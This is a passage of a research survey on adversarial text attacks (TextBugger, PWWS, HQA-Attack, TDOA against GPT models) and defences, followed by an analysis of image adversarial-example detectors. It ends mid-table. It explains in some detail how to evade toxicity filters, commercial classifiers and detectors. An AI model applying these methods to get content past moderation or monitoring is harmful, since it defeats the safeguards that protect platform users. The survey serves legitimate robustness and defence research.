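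Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, had already used this weakness in an attack called DeepWordBug. They point out that there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, while a vocabulary often holds no more than 50,000 words, so a misspelling rarely produces another word the classifier knows. They tried four kinds of misspelling and found little difference between them, as expected if they all become the same unknown word. Enlarging the vocabulary from 5,000 to 20,000 words also made little difference.

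In attacks on IBM Watson and Facebook's fastText, the most frequent change was replacing a character with a look-alike, as in "awfu1ly". Li and colleagues suggest this is because a large table of word vectors may include common typos such as "awfluly", whereas people hardly ever type "awfu1ly". This is a guess, since they couldn't see inside either model, and against Amazon and Microsoft the most frequent change was an inserted space.

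Unknown words can't be the whole explanation, because DeepWordBug also worked on a network that takes single characters as input and has no word list. With up to 30 edits per text, it removed 48% of that network's accuracy on average, compared with 68% for a word-level LSTM.

### When the tokenizer splits words into pieces

BERT and most later language models use a subword tokenizer, which keeps common words whole and builds the rest from shorter pieces in its vocabulary, so a misspelled word seldom becomes "unknown". *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example of "robustness", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "robust" and "ness". The misspelling "robustnesss" becomes "robust", "ness" and "s", so the model still receives the informative part.

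An error in the middle of a word does more harm. "Boston" stays whole, but "bosfon" is split into "bo", "sf" and "on", according to *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022). All three pieces are in the classifier's vocabulary, but they have nothing to do with the city.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found that misspellings hurt BERT, which splits an unfamiliar word into pieces, more than a word-level LSTM, which treats it as "unknown". Their attacker tried every permitted one-character change to a film-review sentence until the label flipped. This reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% and the LSTM's from 79.2% to 58.6%.

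They explain that subwords give the attacker more to choose from. The word-level network treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same input, but BERT's tokenizer can split each one differently, and one of the resulting inputs may change the label. In the invented review, a subword classifier would probably give "awfl", "afwul" and "awfu1" three different scores, so testing every version and keeping the best, as TextBugger does, would help the attacker more than it does against a word-level model.

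The choice of word also matters. In the *Adv-BERT* experiments, one typo in a random word lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 92.9% to 86.1%, and one typo in the word with the largest gradient lowered it to 69.0%.

Another option is to have no fixed vocabulary. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that reads raw bytes and learns how to group them. They built it for Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. To test it, they replaced between 10% and 50% of the letters in English comments with readable substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". The byte-level model did better than two subword models and the older Perspective system at every rate, although all four got worse as the rate rose. Perspective began using the new design in December 2021, at first only for ten additional languages and not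 for English.

### Opposites among the neighbours

The fifth kind of change replaces a word with one of similar meaning, but the nearest neighbour of "worst" in a table of word vectors can be "better". To avoid such pairs, Li and colleagues used GloVe word vectors and took the five nearest words, which they describe as "guaranteed to be semantically similar to the original one".

GloVe does not provide that guarantee, because it also places words close together if they appear in similar sentences. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) list the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Two of these, "cheaper" and "inexpensive", reverse the meaning. They used vectors with the same 300 dimensions as TextBugger's, trained on the same kind of web text, but searched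 a smaller vocabulary, so TextBugger's list for "expensive" may have been slightly different.

TextBugger makes this worse by keeping whichever version lowers the true class's score most. An opposite is likely to do that because it changes what the review says. The similarity limit gives little protection in a long review, where changing one word out of 200 hardly moves the similarity score. Neighbour swaps were among the least used of the five changes, which limited the damage in practice.

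Mrkšić and colleagues also published a fix called counter-fitting, which adjusts existing vectors to push known opposites apart and pull known synonyms together, while keeping other words close to their old neighbours. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". None of these is an opposite, though "afford" is not a synonym.

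Later experiments often include this repair. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), for example, tests classifiers against a TextBugger that uses counter-fitted GloVe vectors. Unlike the original, the TextAttack version also ranks words without ordering the sentences first, and it leaves very common words alone. As with PWWS, a recent result for "TextBugger" may come from a somewhat different attack.

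### How the cost grows with length

Li and colleagues describe the computation TextBugger needs as "sub-linear to the text length", meaning that a text twice as long takes less than twice the work. They don't derive this, and it doesn't follow from the algorithm in general, because step 1 sends every sentence to the classifier.

Suppose sentences have 20 words each, and the attack succeeds after four changes in the first sentence it tries, with five tests per change. Leaving out the query for the original text, the count is:

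| Length of text | Sentences | Deletions | Tests of changes | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 2,000 words | 100 | 20 | 20 | 140 |

A text ten times as long takes only 2.8 times as many queries here, but the sentence queries grow in proportion to the text's length, so for very long texts the total does too. These figures are also for the favourable case. If the attacker has to work through every sentence, the 2,000-word text takes 100 queries for sentences, 2,000 for deletions and 10,000 for tests. Yoo and colleagues found, both in theory and by measurement, that attacks which rank the words once need a number of queries proportional to the text's length. TextBugger's sentence step can reduce that number a lot, but in the worst case it still grows in proportion to the length.

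Li and colleagues' timings fit their description of sub-linear growth. The IMDB reviews were 6.7 times as long as those in MR, the set of short film reviews, and attacks on ten services and models took between 1.4 and 6.4 times as long as on MR. However, in *FastWordBug*, Goodman, Lv and Wang (2020) found that their own implementation of TextBugger made about 550 to 570 queries for IMDB reviews of nearly 200 words and about 70 for news items of about 40 words. A fivefold increase in length therefore brought an eightfold increase in queries. They allowed changes to 10% of the words in the reviews and 15% in the news items, and they used DeepWordBug's four misspellings instead of TextBugger's five changes. Neither comparison isolates the effect of length, so sub-linear growth still describes only some favourable cases.

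### Tests on commercial services in 2018

Li and colleagues attacked ten sentiment-analysis systems and five toxicity detectors, most of them commercial, and compared TextBugger with DeepWordBug. The older attack also ranks words by their effect on the score, but it picks a random misspelling for each without testing it and keeps changing words until it reaches a fixed limit, which was 10% of the words in this comparison.

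| Service and task | Accuracy before | DeepWordBug's success rate | TextBugger's success rate | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, IMDB reviews | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% |
| Microsoft, IMDB reviews | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% |
| IBM Watson, IMDB reviews | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Google, IMDB reviews | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| Mashape, IMDB reviews | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% |
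| Perspective, toxic comments | 98.7% | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% |
| ParallelDots, toxic comments | 72.4% | 79.3% | 82.1% | 4.0% |
| Aylien, toxic comments | 74.5% | 53.1% | 68.4% | 32.0% |

The reviews averaged 216 words, so 1.2% is two or three words. TextBugger took an average of 4.6 seconds to attack Amazon's service, compared with 44 seconds for DeepWordBug, which has to query the classifier about every word in the review before changing any.

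The toxicity detectors were harder to fool than most of the sentiment services. The result for Aylien is weaker than it appears from the success rate alone, because a comment with a third of its words altered would look strange to any moderator.

Li and colleagues also tried transfer attacks, using texts they had generated against their own models. Between 14.5% and 39.5% of these texts fooled the sentiment services, depending on the model, the service and the type of review. The range for toxic comments was 23.1% to 54.3%. An attacker who has used up a service's free queries could therefore still get some texts past it.

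All of this is now history. Li and colleagues reported the attacks to the companies, which replied that they would fix the problem in their next versions. Perspective itself is about to disappear: according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until December 31, 2026 and then closes. (Jigsaw is the Google unit behind it.)

### What human readers noticed

Li and colleagues asked 297 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 500 original and 500 altered texts, a mixture of film reviews and online comments. Every altered text had fooled its target classifier. Three workers judged each text, and no worker labelled more than 20. The workers correctly labelled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. In both groups, most of the mistakes were on texts with ambiguous wording.

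The 0.6-point gap is much smaller than the five-point drop that PWWS caused for readers of film reviews. Readers can recover the original word from "awfu1" but not from a badly chosen synonym.

The workers also marked anything in the texts that looked wrong. They found 30.1% of the attack's changes and 38.0% of the mistakes already there, so the changes were no more conspicuous than ordinary errors. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot, followed by look-alike characters, although readers seldom noticed a "1" in place of an "l". They were worst at spotting words replaced by their neighbours in embedding space, which is a problem because these changes are the most likely to alter the meaning.

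### Correcting the spelling first

A service could run a spell checker on every text before classifying it. Li and colleagues tried this with a Microsoft spelling service that takes context into account:

| Service and task | TextBugger, before → after correction | DeepWordBug, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, IMDB reviews | 100% → 20.8% | 68.1% → 9.8% |
| Microsoft, IMDB reviews | 100% → 32.2% | 56.3% → 15.9% |
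| Google, IMDB reviews | 70.1% → 22.2% | 43.6% → 15.9% |
| Perspective, toxic comments | 60.1% → 35.6% | 33.5% → 16.5% |
| Aylien, toxic comments | 68.4% → 42.7% | 53.1% → 30.4% |

Spell checking was much less effective on the toxic comments than on the reviews. The spell checker was best at repairing inserted spaces in the reviews and deleted letters in the comments, but it repaired fewer than 40% of the swapped letters in the comments. It reversed fewer than 10% of the near-synonym replacements, since these are correctly spelled words. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, class TextBugger as a character-level attack, the type that spell checkers are meant to counter, but one of its five changes replaces whole words.

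These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker chose every change without knowing that a spell checker would be run on the finished texts. An adaptive attacker would use more neighbour swaps, as Li and colleagues point out, or would run the spell checker on each candidate before testing it.

Pruthi and colleagues let their attacker search against the classifier and the spell checker together. After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker, raised BERT's accuracy under one-character attacks from 45.8% to 67.0%, but lowered the word-level LSTM's from 58.6% to 55.8%. A spell checker sometimes changes a misspelling to the wrong word. For a word-level model, this can turn a harmless unknown word into a misleading known one, which gives the attacker back some of the choice that the fixed vocabulary had taken away.

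Their own defence is a small network trained to recognise misspelled words. It reads the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input. When it doesn't recognise a word, the best-performing version replaces it with a neutral word such as "a". This raised BERT's accuracy under attack to 75.0%. Another version recognised words more accurately but protected BERT slightly less (73.0%), because it left the attacker with more distinct outputs to choose from. None of these tests included synonyms, and a network that only repairs spelling can't be expected to change a correctly spelled synonym.

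Spelling correction also has a downside for normal users. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) argue in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* that correction can't solve the problem because there is often no single correct form to restore. "Labor" and "labour" are both right, and a tool that standardises everything can erase dialect that a later step might need.

### Training on altered texts

Li and colleagues also tried adversarial training on their own classifiers, adding 2,000 altered texts to each training set. On IMDB, the attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 11.6% against the LSTM and from 90.5% to 15.7% against the CNN. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by about two percentage points for the LSTM and about four for the CNN.

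The lower success rates measure the share of previously generated adversarial texts that still fooled the retrained classifiers. Nobody ran TextBugger again on the retrained classifiers, so a new search might still have succeeded.

Pruthi and colleagues reran their attack after each round of training and kept adding new adversarial examples until accuracy stopped improving. Accuracy under one-character attacks still rose only from 45.8% to 47.0%. BERT had learned to handle misspellings of the words in its training examples, but the attacker misspelled other words.

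## Text attacks on current models, and whether the meaning survives

When PWWS and TextBugger came out, most text classifiers were convolutional networks or LSTMs. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's large language models, have largely replaced them. In 2025, *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* ran the TextAttack versions of both attacks on 13 transformers. The test texts came from SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews. All 13 models are small by current standards, with fewer than 500 million parameters each. The table shows five of them:

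| Model | Accuracy before attack | After PWWS | After TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 92.1% | 13.8% | 30.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.2% | 20.9% | 41.9% |
| DeBERTa-large | 96.5% | 22.2% | 48.2% |
| OPT-large | 93.3% | 12.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.5% | 16.9% | 34.7% |

Across the 13 models, PWWS succeeded on 75% to 87% of the sentences and TextBugger on 50% to 69%. Against BERT-base, PWWS used 128 queries on average and TextBugger 41. Model size made little difference to PWWS. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa resisted it somewhat better than the base versions, but the large versions of DeBERTa and OPT resisted it slightly less well.

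The task mattered more. Under PWWS, BERT kept 42.0% accuracy at telling subjective sentences from objective ones, but only 4.4% at deciding whether two sentences were paraphrases (the MRPC dataset). TextBugger reduced its accuracy on MRPC to 3.3%.

### Removing what the words have in common

The same paper proposes a defence called PuRE. A transformer's last layer holds one vector for each piece of the text, and these vectors usually share a dominant direction. PuRE finds that direction separately for each text and subtracts it:

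$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

Each row of *X* is the vector of one piece, and *v*₁ is a vector of length 1 along the dominant direction, the top principal component. Suppose a text has two pieces with vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1). The dominant direction is (1, 0), so the subtraction removes what the vectors have in common and leaves their differing parts, (0, 1) and (0, −1). PuRE then reweights the vectors by how they relate to each other and averages them. The idea behind the subtraction is that very common words dominate the shared direction, help little in predicting the correct label, and give attackers something predictable to exploit.

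The PuRE defence raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS from 13.8% to 36.0%, and under TextBugger from 30.4% to 47.2%. It lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by about one percentage point. The best of nine other defences reached 24.0% against PWWS and 42.4% against TextBugger. Accuracy under PWWS on Qwen2.5, the most recent model tested, was 16.9% with or without PuRE. Subtracting three directions instead of one raised it to 21.9%.

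On BERT, the subtraction alone raised accuracy after PWWS to only 16.8%, while the reweighting alone raised it to 21.8%. The two together did much better than either alone.

Randomness also contributed to PuRE's accuracy under attack, because PuRE finds the dominant direction with a fast approximation that uses random numbers. When the researchers calculated the direction exactly, accuracy after PWWS fell from 36.0% to 30.2% on SST2. On the paraphrase task it fell from 18.6% to 5.1%, hardly better than with no defence, although the exact version was also less accurate before any attack. Random operations add noise to the scores that PWWS subtracts from one another, so they can mislead the search even though the adversarial examples still exist. An attacker who knew about PuRE could reduce this noise by repeating each query and averaging the scores. The experiments didn't include an adaptive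 attack, which the researchers call a necessary next step.

### Longer texts and smaller budgets

The PuRE experiments don't report how many words the attacks changed. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does, but for a different task, telling machine-written text from human writing. Against a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, PWWS succeeded on 61.5% of texts and changed 4.7% of the words. It needed 1,198 queries per text, about nine times as many as on SST2, probably because these texts are much longer than SST2's single sentences.

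They then trained the classifier together with an attack of their own, updating both in every step so that the adversarial examples became harder as the classifier improved. PWWS succeeded on only 5.9% of texts against the finished classifier. This is better evidence than the retraining tests in the original PWWS and TextBugger papers, because PWWS searched for new adversarial examples against the defended model, and the classifier had never trained on PWWS examples. However, the attack used in training still succeeded on 46.1% of texts, down from 96.6%, so resistance to PWWS does not reliably indicate resistance to other attacks.

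A tight limit on queries stops PWWS almost completely. In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) allowed ten queries per text and tested eight datasets, including spam, toxic comments and disinformation. PWWS failed on every text in seven of them and succeeded on 0.2% of texts in the eighth. It has to query the model about every word before it replaces any, so ten queries are too few for an ordinary sentence.

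### Restoring words when only the label is visible

An attacker who gets no scores can't rank words as PWWS and TextBugger do. The usual solution, as in the Boundary Attack, is to start from an input the classifier already gets wrong and work back towards the original. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this to words.

The attacker first replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. The result is usually a heavily altered text. The attacker then puts original words back, one at a time, choosing each with this rule:

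$$w_* = \arg\max_{w_i}\ \mathrm{Sim}(x, x'(w_i))\cdot C(x'(w_i))$$

Here *x* is the original text and *x*′(*w*ᵢ) is the altered text with the original word *w*ᵢ restored. Sim is the similarity between the two, and *C* is 1 if the classifier is still wrong and 0 if it is right. The attacker repeatedly restores the word that brings the text closest to the original while keeping the classifier wrong, and stops when restoring any remaining word would make it right.

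Suppose the original is "a weak script and awful acting", and the attacker has reached "a feeble screenplay and dreadful performing", which the classifier calls positive. With invented similarities, the restorations might go like this:

| Word to restore | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.88, still wrong | already restored | already restored |
| acting | 0.87, still wrong | 0.93, correct | 0.95, correct |
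| weak | 0.86, correct | 0.92, correct | 0.94, correct |
| script | 0.84, still wrong | 0.91, still wrong | already restored |

The attacker restores "awful", then "script", and is left with "a feeble script and awful performing". Testing every restoration takes nine queries. The attacker can compute the similarities without querying the classifier, so it can test the most similar text first in each round, which reduces the total to six queries.

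Restoring a word corresponds to the Boundary Attack's inward move, but when the move fails, the attacker can't try a smaller one, because "performing" either becomes "acting" or doesn't. The attacker can only look for a better synonym for that position.

To do that, the attacker visits the remaining changed words in a random order that favours replacements already close in meaning to the original. For each one, the attacker tests a few random synonyms and picks the one that gives the highest similarity while the label stays wrong, called the transition word. The attacker then samples synonyms of the transition word to find a search direction. If the text has a similarity of 0.95 with the transition word, 0.97 with one sampled synonym and 0.94 with another, the differences are +0.02 and −0.01. Liu and colleagues divide these by the sum of their sizes, which gives weights of 2/3 and −1/3. The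 search direction is two-thirds of the vector from the transition word to the better synonym, minus one-third of the vector from the transition word to the worse one. Among the original word's synonyms that keep the label wrong, the attacker chooses the one that lies most nearly in that direction. The procedure then repeats, starting with another attempt to restore words.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* tested HQA-Attack and PWWS on the same XLM-RoBERTa classifier:

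| | PWWS | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sees | scores | label only |
| Success rate | 61.5% | 88.1% |
| Mean queries | 1,198 | 284 |
| Words changed | 4.7% | 23.6% |
| Similarity to the original | 0.949 | 0.885 |

The attack that could not see the model's scores succeeded more often and used a quarter of the queries, but it replaced nearly one word in four, five times as many as the other attack. A reader would probably notice that many changes. Comparing success rates alone would give the false impression that seeing scores is no advantage.

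### Language models that choose their own labels

Another difficulty is that a large language model used as a classifier can answer with a label that isn't on the list. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to choose among six emotions, including joy and love, and answers "Happy". Other classifiers return several labels at once, and the number varies from text to text.

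The TDOA attack turns the varying labels into three fixed groups. The attacker sends 50 texts to the target and collects the labels it returns. A separate model converts each text and its labels into a vector, and a standard clustering method sorts the vectors into the groups. Ideally, texts labeled "Joy", "Love" and "Happy" end up in the same group. The attacker then trains a substitute classifier to predict the group from the text.

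The attacker can read the substitute's scores, so word ranking works again. For each text, the attacker picks the group farthest from it in meaning, then deletes each word in turn to see how much that group's score rises. In the paper's example, a complaint about awful food, "hate" and "awful" rank highest, and the attacker replaces "hate" with "abhor". The attacker stops replacing words when the substitute changes its answer or the similarity falls to 0.94, then sends the altered text to the real target. This makes it a transfer attack.

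Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken. They used one dataset of Twitter messages expressing six emotions and another, SST5, of film reviews graded from "very negative" to "very positive".

| Attack | Queries per text | GPT-4o, emotions | GPT-4.1, emotions | GPT-4o, reviews | GPT-4.1, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | about 7 | 32.4% | 32.4% | 36.3% | see below |
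| CE Attack | 12 to 17 | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| TDOA, one attempt | 1 | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, five attempts | 5 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |

CE stands for confidence elicitation, in which the attacker gets the language model to state how confident it is and uses that in place of a score. The table omits HQA-Attack's last result because the paper gives the same success rate, similarity and query count for GPT-4.1 on both datasets, which looks like a copying error. TDOA's query counts exclude the 50 texts needed to train the substitute, but these would add little to the total for an attacker with thousands of texts to alter.

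This comparison omits PWWS and TextBugger because the researchers treated both GPT models as returning only labels. They did run a version of TextBugger, which they list as using gradients, on two smaller transformers trained on the graded reviews. It succeeded on 79.1% and 69.1% of texts, compared with 37.5% and 28.5% for HQA-Attack. Unlike in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, the attack with more access did much better. One likely reason is that HQA-Attack used only about 35 queries per text this time, which leaves few for restoring and improving words.

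When GPT-4o paraphrased each text before classification, TDOA's one-attempt success rate on the emotion messages fell from 40.8% to 21.4% against GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% against GPT-4.1. On the reviews, paraphrasing lowered the success rate by only about six points. Warning the model in the prompt that the text might be adversarial helped less than paraphrasing for both models on both datasets, though the difference on the reviews was only about two points.

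I would be careful with the success rates, because Wang and colleagues count an attack on a language model as successful whenever the new label differs from the old one. This includes changes from "joy" to "happy" and from "negative" to "very negative". A near-synonym can easily be a little stronger or weaker than the word it replaces, so some of the new labels may be correct.

### From "funny" to "laughable"

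These attack programs stop when the classifier's answer changes, and they rely on a synonym list or a similarity score to preserve the meaning. None of them tests whether a person would still give the altered text its original label.

The examples that Ren and colleagues published for PWWS show how unreliable that protection is. In the review where "7" replaced the rating "1/10", the reviewer still explains that the score "was the lowest" and ends by calling the film "a huge no-no". A reader would still call the review negative, so the classifier's answer, "positive", is a real error. But the stated rating has changed completely, and if the task had been to predict it, "7" would arguably have become the right answer.

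Another review describes a film as "funny as hell", which PWWS changed to "laughable as hell". The classifier had been 96.7% confident that the review was positive and switched to negative with 74.8% confidence. "Laughable" usually means ridiculous, so the phrase changed from praise to mockery. The review as a whole is still positive because it goes on to recommend the film highly.

Other substitutions vary in quality. "Hilarious" became "uproarious", which is a fair substitute. "A great show" became "a big show", which removes the praise. One reviewer needed three attempts to get through a film, and PWWS changed the number to seven. That makes the review harsher, yet the classifier changed its label from negative to positive. This shows a weakness more convincingly than most synonym swaps do, because the change should have made a positive label less likely.

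Ren and colleagues criticise an earlier attack that cut accuracy to below 5% by replacing five words. They object that it did not limit how much the meaning could change and sometimes replaced words with antonyms.

In all three of the damaging PWWS examples ("7", "laughable" and "big"), the rest of a long review preserves the label. A single sentence lacks that context. If the whole review had been "this movie was funny as hell", changing "funny" to "laughable" could well have made "negative" correct. The transformer results above come from single sentences, so the reassuring reader tests on full-length reviews don't apply to them. The paraphrase task is even more sensitive to word changes because its label depends on whether two sentences mean the same thing. Replacing a word in one of them with something slightly different can make "no" the correct answer. Some of BERT's drop to 4.4% may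 therefore come from correctly classifying pairs whose meanings now differ.

### Two hundred sentences

In *TextShield*, a paper about a defence, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that many researchers skip this check. In their own sample of 200 altered sentences, the share they judged to still deserve the original label was 95.0% for PWWS, 93.0% for TextFooler (another synonym attack), and 96.4% and 94.3% for two attacks that use genetic algorithms.

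These figures suggest that label changes are uncommon, but the check was small. It isn't clear whether the 200 sentences were for each attack or for all four together. Neither 96.4% nor 94.3% gives a whole number of sentences out of 200 or 50, so the split may have been uneven or the figures may be averages over several readers. If PWWS accounted for about 50 sentences, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 98%. The judges were also the researchers, who knew the texts had been altered.

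The sample may also have included failed attacks. In the paper's main experiment, an undefended BERT classified 40.7% of the PWWS-altered IMDB reviews correctly. A substitution that changes a review's true label is especially likely to change the classifier's answer too, so reviews whose true label changed are probably concentrated among the successful attacks. If the true label had changed in 5% of all altered reviews, and all of these counted as successes, they would make up about 8% of the successes.

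The effect on a success rate is simple to work out. PWWS fooled BERT on 85% of the SST2 sentences it had classified correctly. The table shows how many real errors that represents, depending on how often the original label survived:

| Successful texts that kept their label | Reported success rate | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 81% |
| 80% | 85% | 68% |
| 50% | 85% | 43% |

Only the 95% figure comes from a measurement, and that was on other datasets. At 95%, the correction is minor and BERT is still very easy to fool, but at 50%, half of its apparent errors would be correct answers to inputs whose meaning had changed.

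Attacks that rewrite more of the text run a greater risk of changing its meaning. Na and colleagues propose an attack that needs no queries to the target. It keeps the first half of a text and has GPT-2, a small language model, write a new ending that pushes a substitute classifier towards the wrong answer. The attack succeeded on 54.6% of texts in a dataset about sensitive information, but this figure counts any answer that differs from the original text's label as a success. If the sensitive details were in the half that GPT-2 replaced, "not sensitive" is the correct label for the new text.

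### What stricter limits cost

Researchers can demand a higher similarity score, require replacements to fit the grammar, or have people read the altered texts and discard the bad ones.

Grammar rules are the weakest of these safeguards against changed meaning. The attack in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, for example, can replace a word only with another of the same part of speech. "Funny" and "laughable" are both adjectives, so that rule would allow the swap.

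A stricter similarity limit lowers the success rate, and Wang and colleagues' results give an indirect estimate of how much. When they sorted labels into four groups instead of two, the farthest group was more distant from the original text, and TDOA had to change the meaning more to reach it. Average similarity fell from 0.976 to 0.947, while the success rate on the GPT models rose from 38.0% to 50.4%. By this estimate, raising average similarity by 0.029 lowers the success rate by about 12 percentage points. They varied the number of groups and not the similarity limit itself, so a direct test might give a different estimate.

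A better search can make up for a stricter limit. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, PWWS succeeded on 61.5% of texts with an average similarity of 0.949, while Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 96.6% with a similarity of 0.951. A low success rate under strict limits may therefore mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack searched badly.

People can check directly whether each altered text keeps its meaning and discard those that don't. If they discard 5% of the successful texts, an 85% success rate becomes 81%, as in the table above. The larger drawback is the labour, which led Shen and colleagues to check only 200 of their more than a thousand altered texts. This is a serious obstacle for a researcher who wants to measure a classifier on a whole test set, but not for a spammer who needs one message to get through and can read it before sending it.

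## Why image detectors built on white-box attacks can miss black-box ones

Researchers have mostly developed image detectors using examples from white-box attacks such as PGD. Some of these detectors miss most of the images that the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump produce, while others detect them more easily than those from PGD. Detection depends less on whether the attacker used gradients than on how far the altered image lies past the decision boundary and how the attack spread the change over the pixels.

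### What detectors measure

Each hidden layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for an image. These numbers are the image's coordinates in a space with many dimensions, where images of the same class tend to lie close together. Two well-known detectors look for images that lie in an unusual place in this space.

Kernel density measures how well an image fits among the training images of the class that the classifier has given it. If *h*(*x*) stands for the activations of image *x*, and *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the training images of that class, the density is

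$$K(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2}$$

A nearby training image adds almost 1 to the sum and a distant one adds almost nothing, with σ setting the distance scale. An altered bagel that the classifier labels a piano may have activations far from those of real pianos, which gives it a low density. The KD+BU detector combines this density with Bayesian uncertainty, which it estimates by classifying the image many times with random parts of the network switched off and recording how much the scores vary.

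Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ from an image to its *k* nearest neighbours, again measured on the activations:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.7, while neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. The second estimate is higher because a point in a space with many dimensions typically has no close neighbours and many at almost the same distance. The detector relies on adversarial examples having higher LIDs than normal images.

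Neither measure comes with a natural threshold, so the developer uses attack examples to set one. They compute the measure for normal images, normal images with random noise, and adversarial examples. They then train logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to separate the adversarial examples from the other two groups. The detector's criterion therefore depends on which attack the developer chose.

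Feature squeezing needs no attack examples. It classifies each image before and after simplifying it. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) used three simplifications for CIFAR-10: cutting the 256 brightness levels to 32, replacing each pixel with the median of a 2-by-2 block, and averaging similar patches. Suppose an altered image of a bagel scores 0.60 for "piano" and 0.40 for "bagel", and the simplified version scores 0.15 and 0.85. Each score has changed by 0.45, for a total of 0.90. The detector takes the largest total among the three simplifications and flags the image if that total exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold at the value that 5% of normal images exceed.

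MagNet measures distance from normal data more directly. The developer trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on normal images only. The autoencoder should reproduce normal images well and unusual ones badly, so MagNet flags an image when the output differs greatly from the input. MagNet can also compare the classifier's predictions for the original and reconstructed images, but Aldahdooh and colleagues tested only the method based on the difference between input and output.

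Attack examples can still influence these two designs indirectly. A developer who tries many simplifications and keeps those that work best against PGD will end up with a detector suited to PGD, even if they set its threshold using only normal images.

### Eight detectors against HopSkipJump

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same classifiers and attacks. Besides the four above, they included:

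- NSS (natural scene statistics), which computes 18 statistics from the pixels and learns from PGD examples.
- DNR and SFAD, which train extra classifiers on the hidden layers and flag an image if these are unsure of its class. SFAD also flags it if they disagree with the main classifier.
- NIC, which learns what normal activations look like in each layer.

Their HopSkipJump attack ran for 40 rounds, with at most 100 random directions in each, and fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on every image. The PGD column below uses an L-infinity limit of 8 brightness levels, and the white-box average covers 18 attack settings. Where a detector had different false positive rates for PGD and HopSkipJump, the table gives both in that order.

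| Detector | Learned from | PGD | White-box average | HopSkipJump | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | the attack under test | 92.3% | 46.3% | 28.0% | 1.0% / 7.2% |
| LID | the attack under test | 94.4% | 67.1% | 88.3% | 1.8% / 11.2% |
| NSS | PGD | 57.1% | 47.9% | 21.4% | 6.6% |
| Feature squeezing | normal images | 8.2% | 43.9% | 84.2% | 5.1% |
| MagNet | normal images | 0.6% | 10.1% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
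| DNR | normal images | 11.3% | 27.2% | 38.8% | 10.0% |
| SFAD | normal images | 29.5% | 51.7% | 95.6% | 10.9% |
| NIC | normal images | 100% | 78.7% | 67.5% | 10.1% |

MagNet flagged HopSkipJump's images slightly less often than normal ones, so it was useless for detecting this attack. SFAD did best, but the research group that compared the detectors also developed it, and its false positive rate is high. If 100 of a service's 10,000 daily images came from HopSkipJump, SFAD would catch about 96 of them but also flag about 1,080 normal images. Feature squeezing would catch 84 and flag about 500 normal images.

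Only the NSS row shows how a detector trained on a white-box attack performs against HopSkipJump. Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained KD+BU and LID for every attack, including HopSkipJump. LID's 88.3% may therefore be higher than an operator could expect after training on PGD alone. KD+BU scored only 28.0% on an attack it had trained on, so its low score doesn't reflect a failure to generalise.

The same attack gave very different results on two other image collections, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes).

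| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
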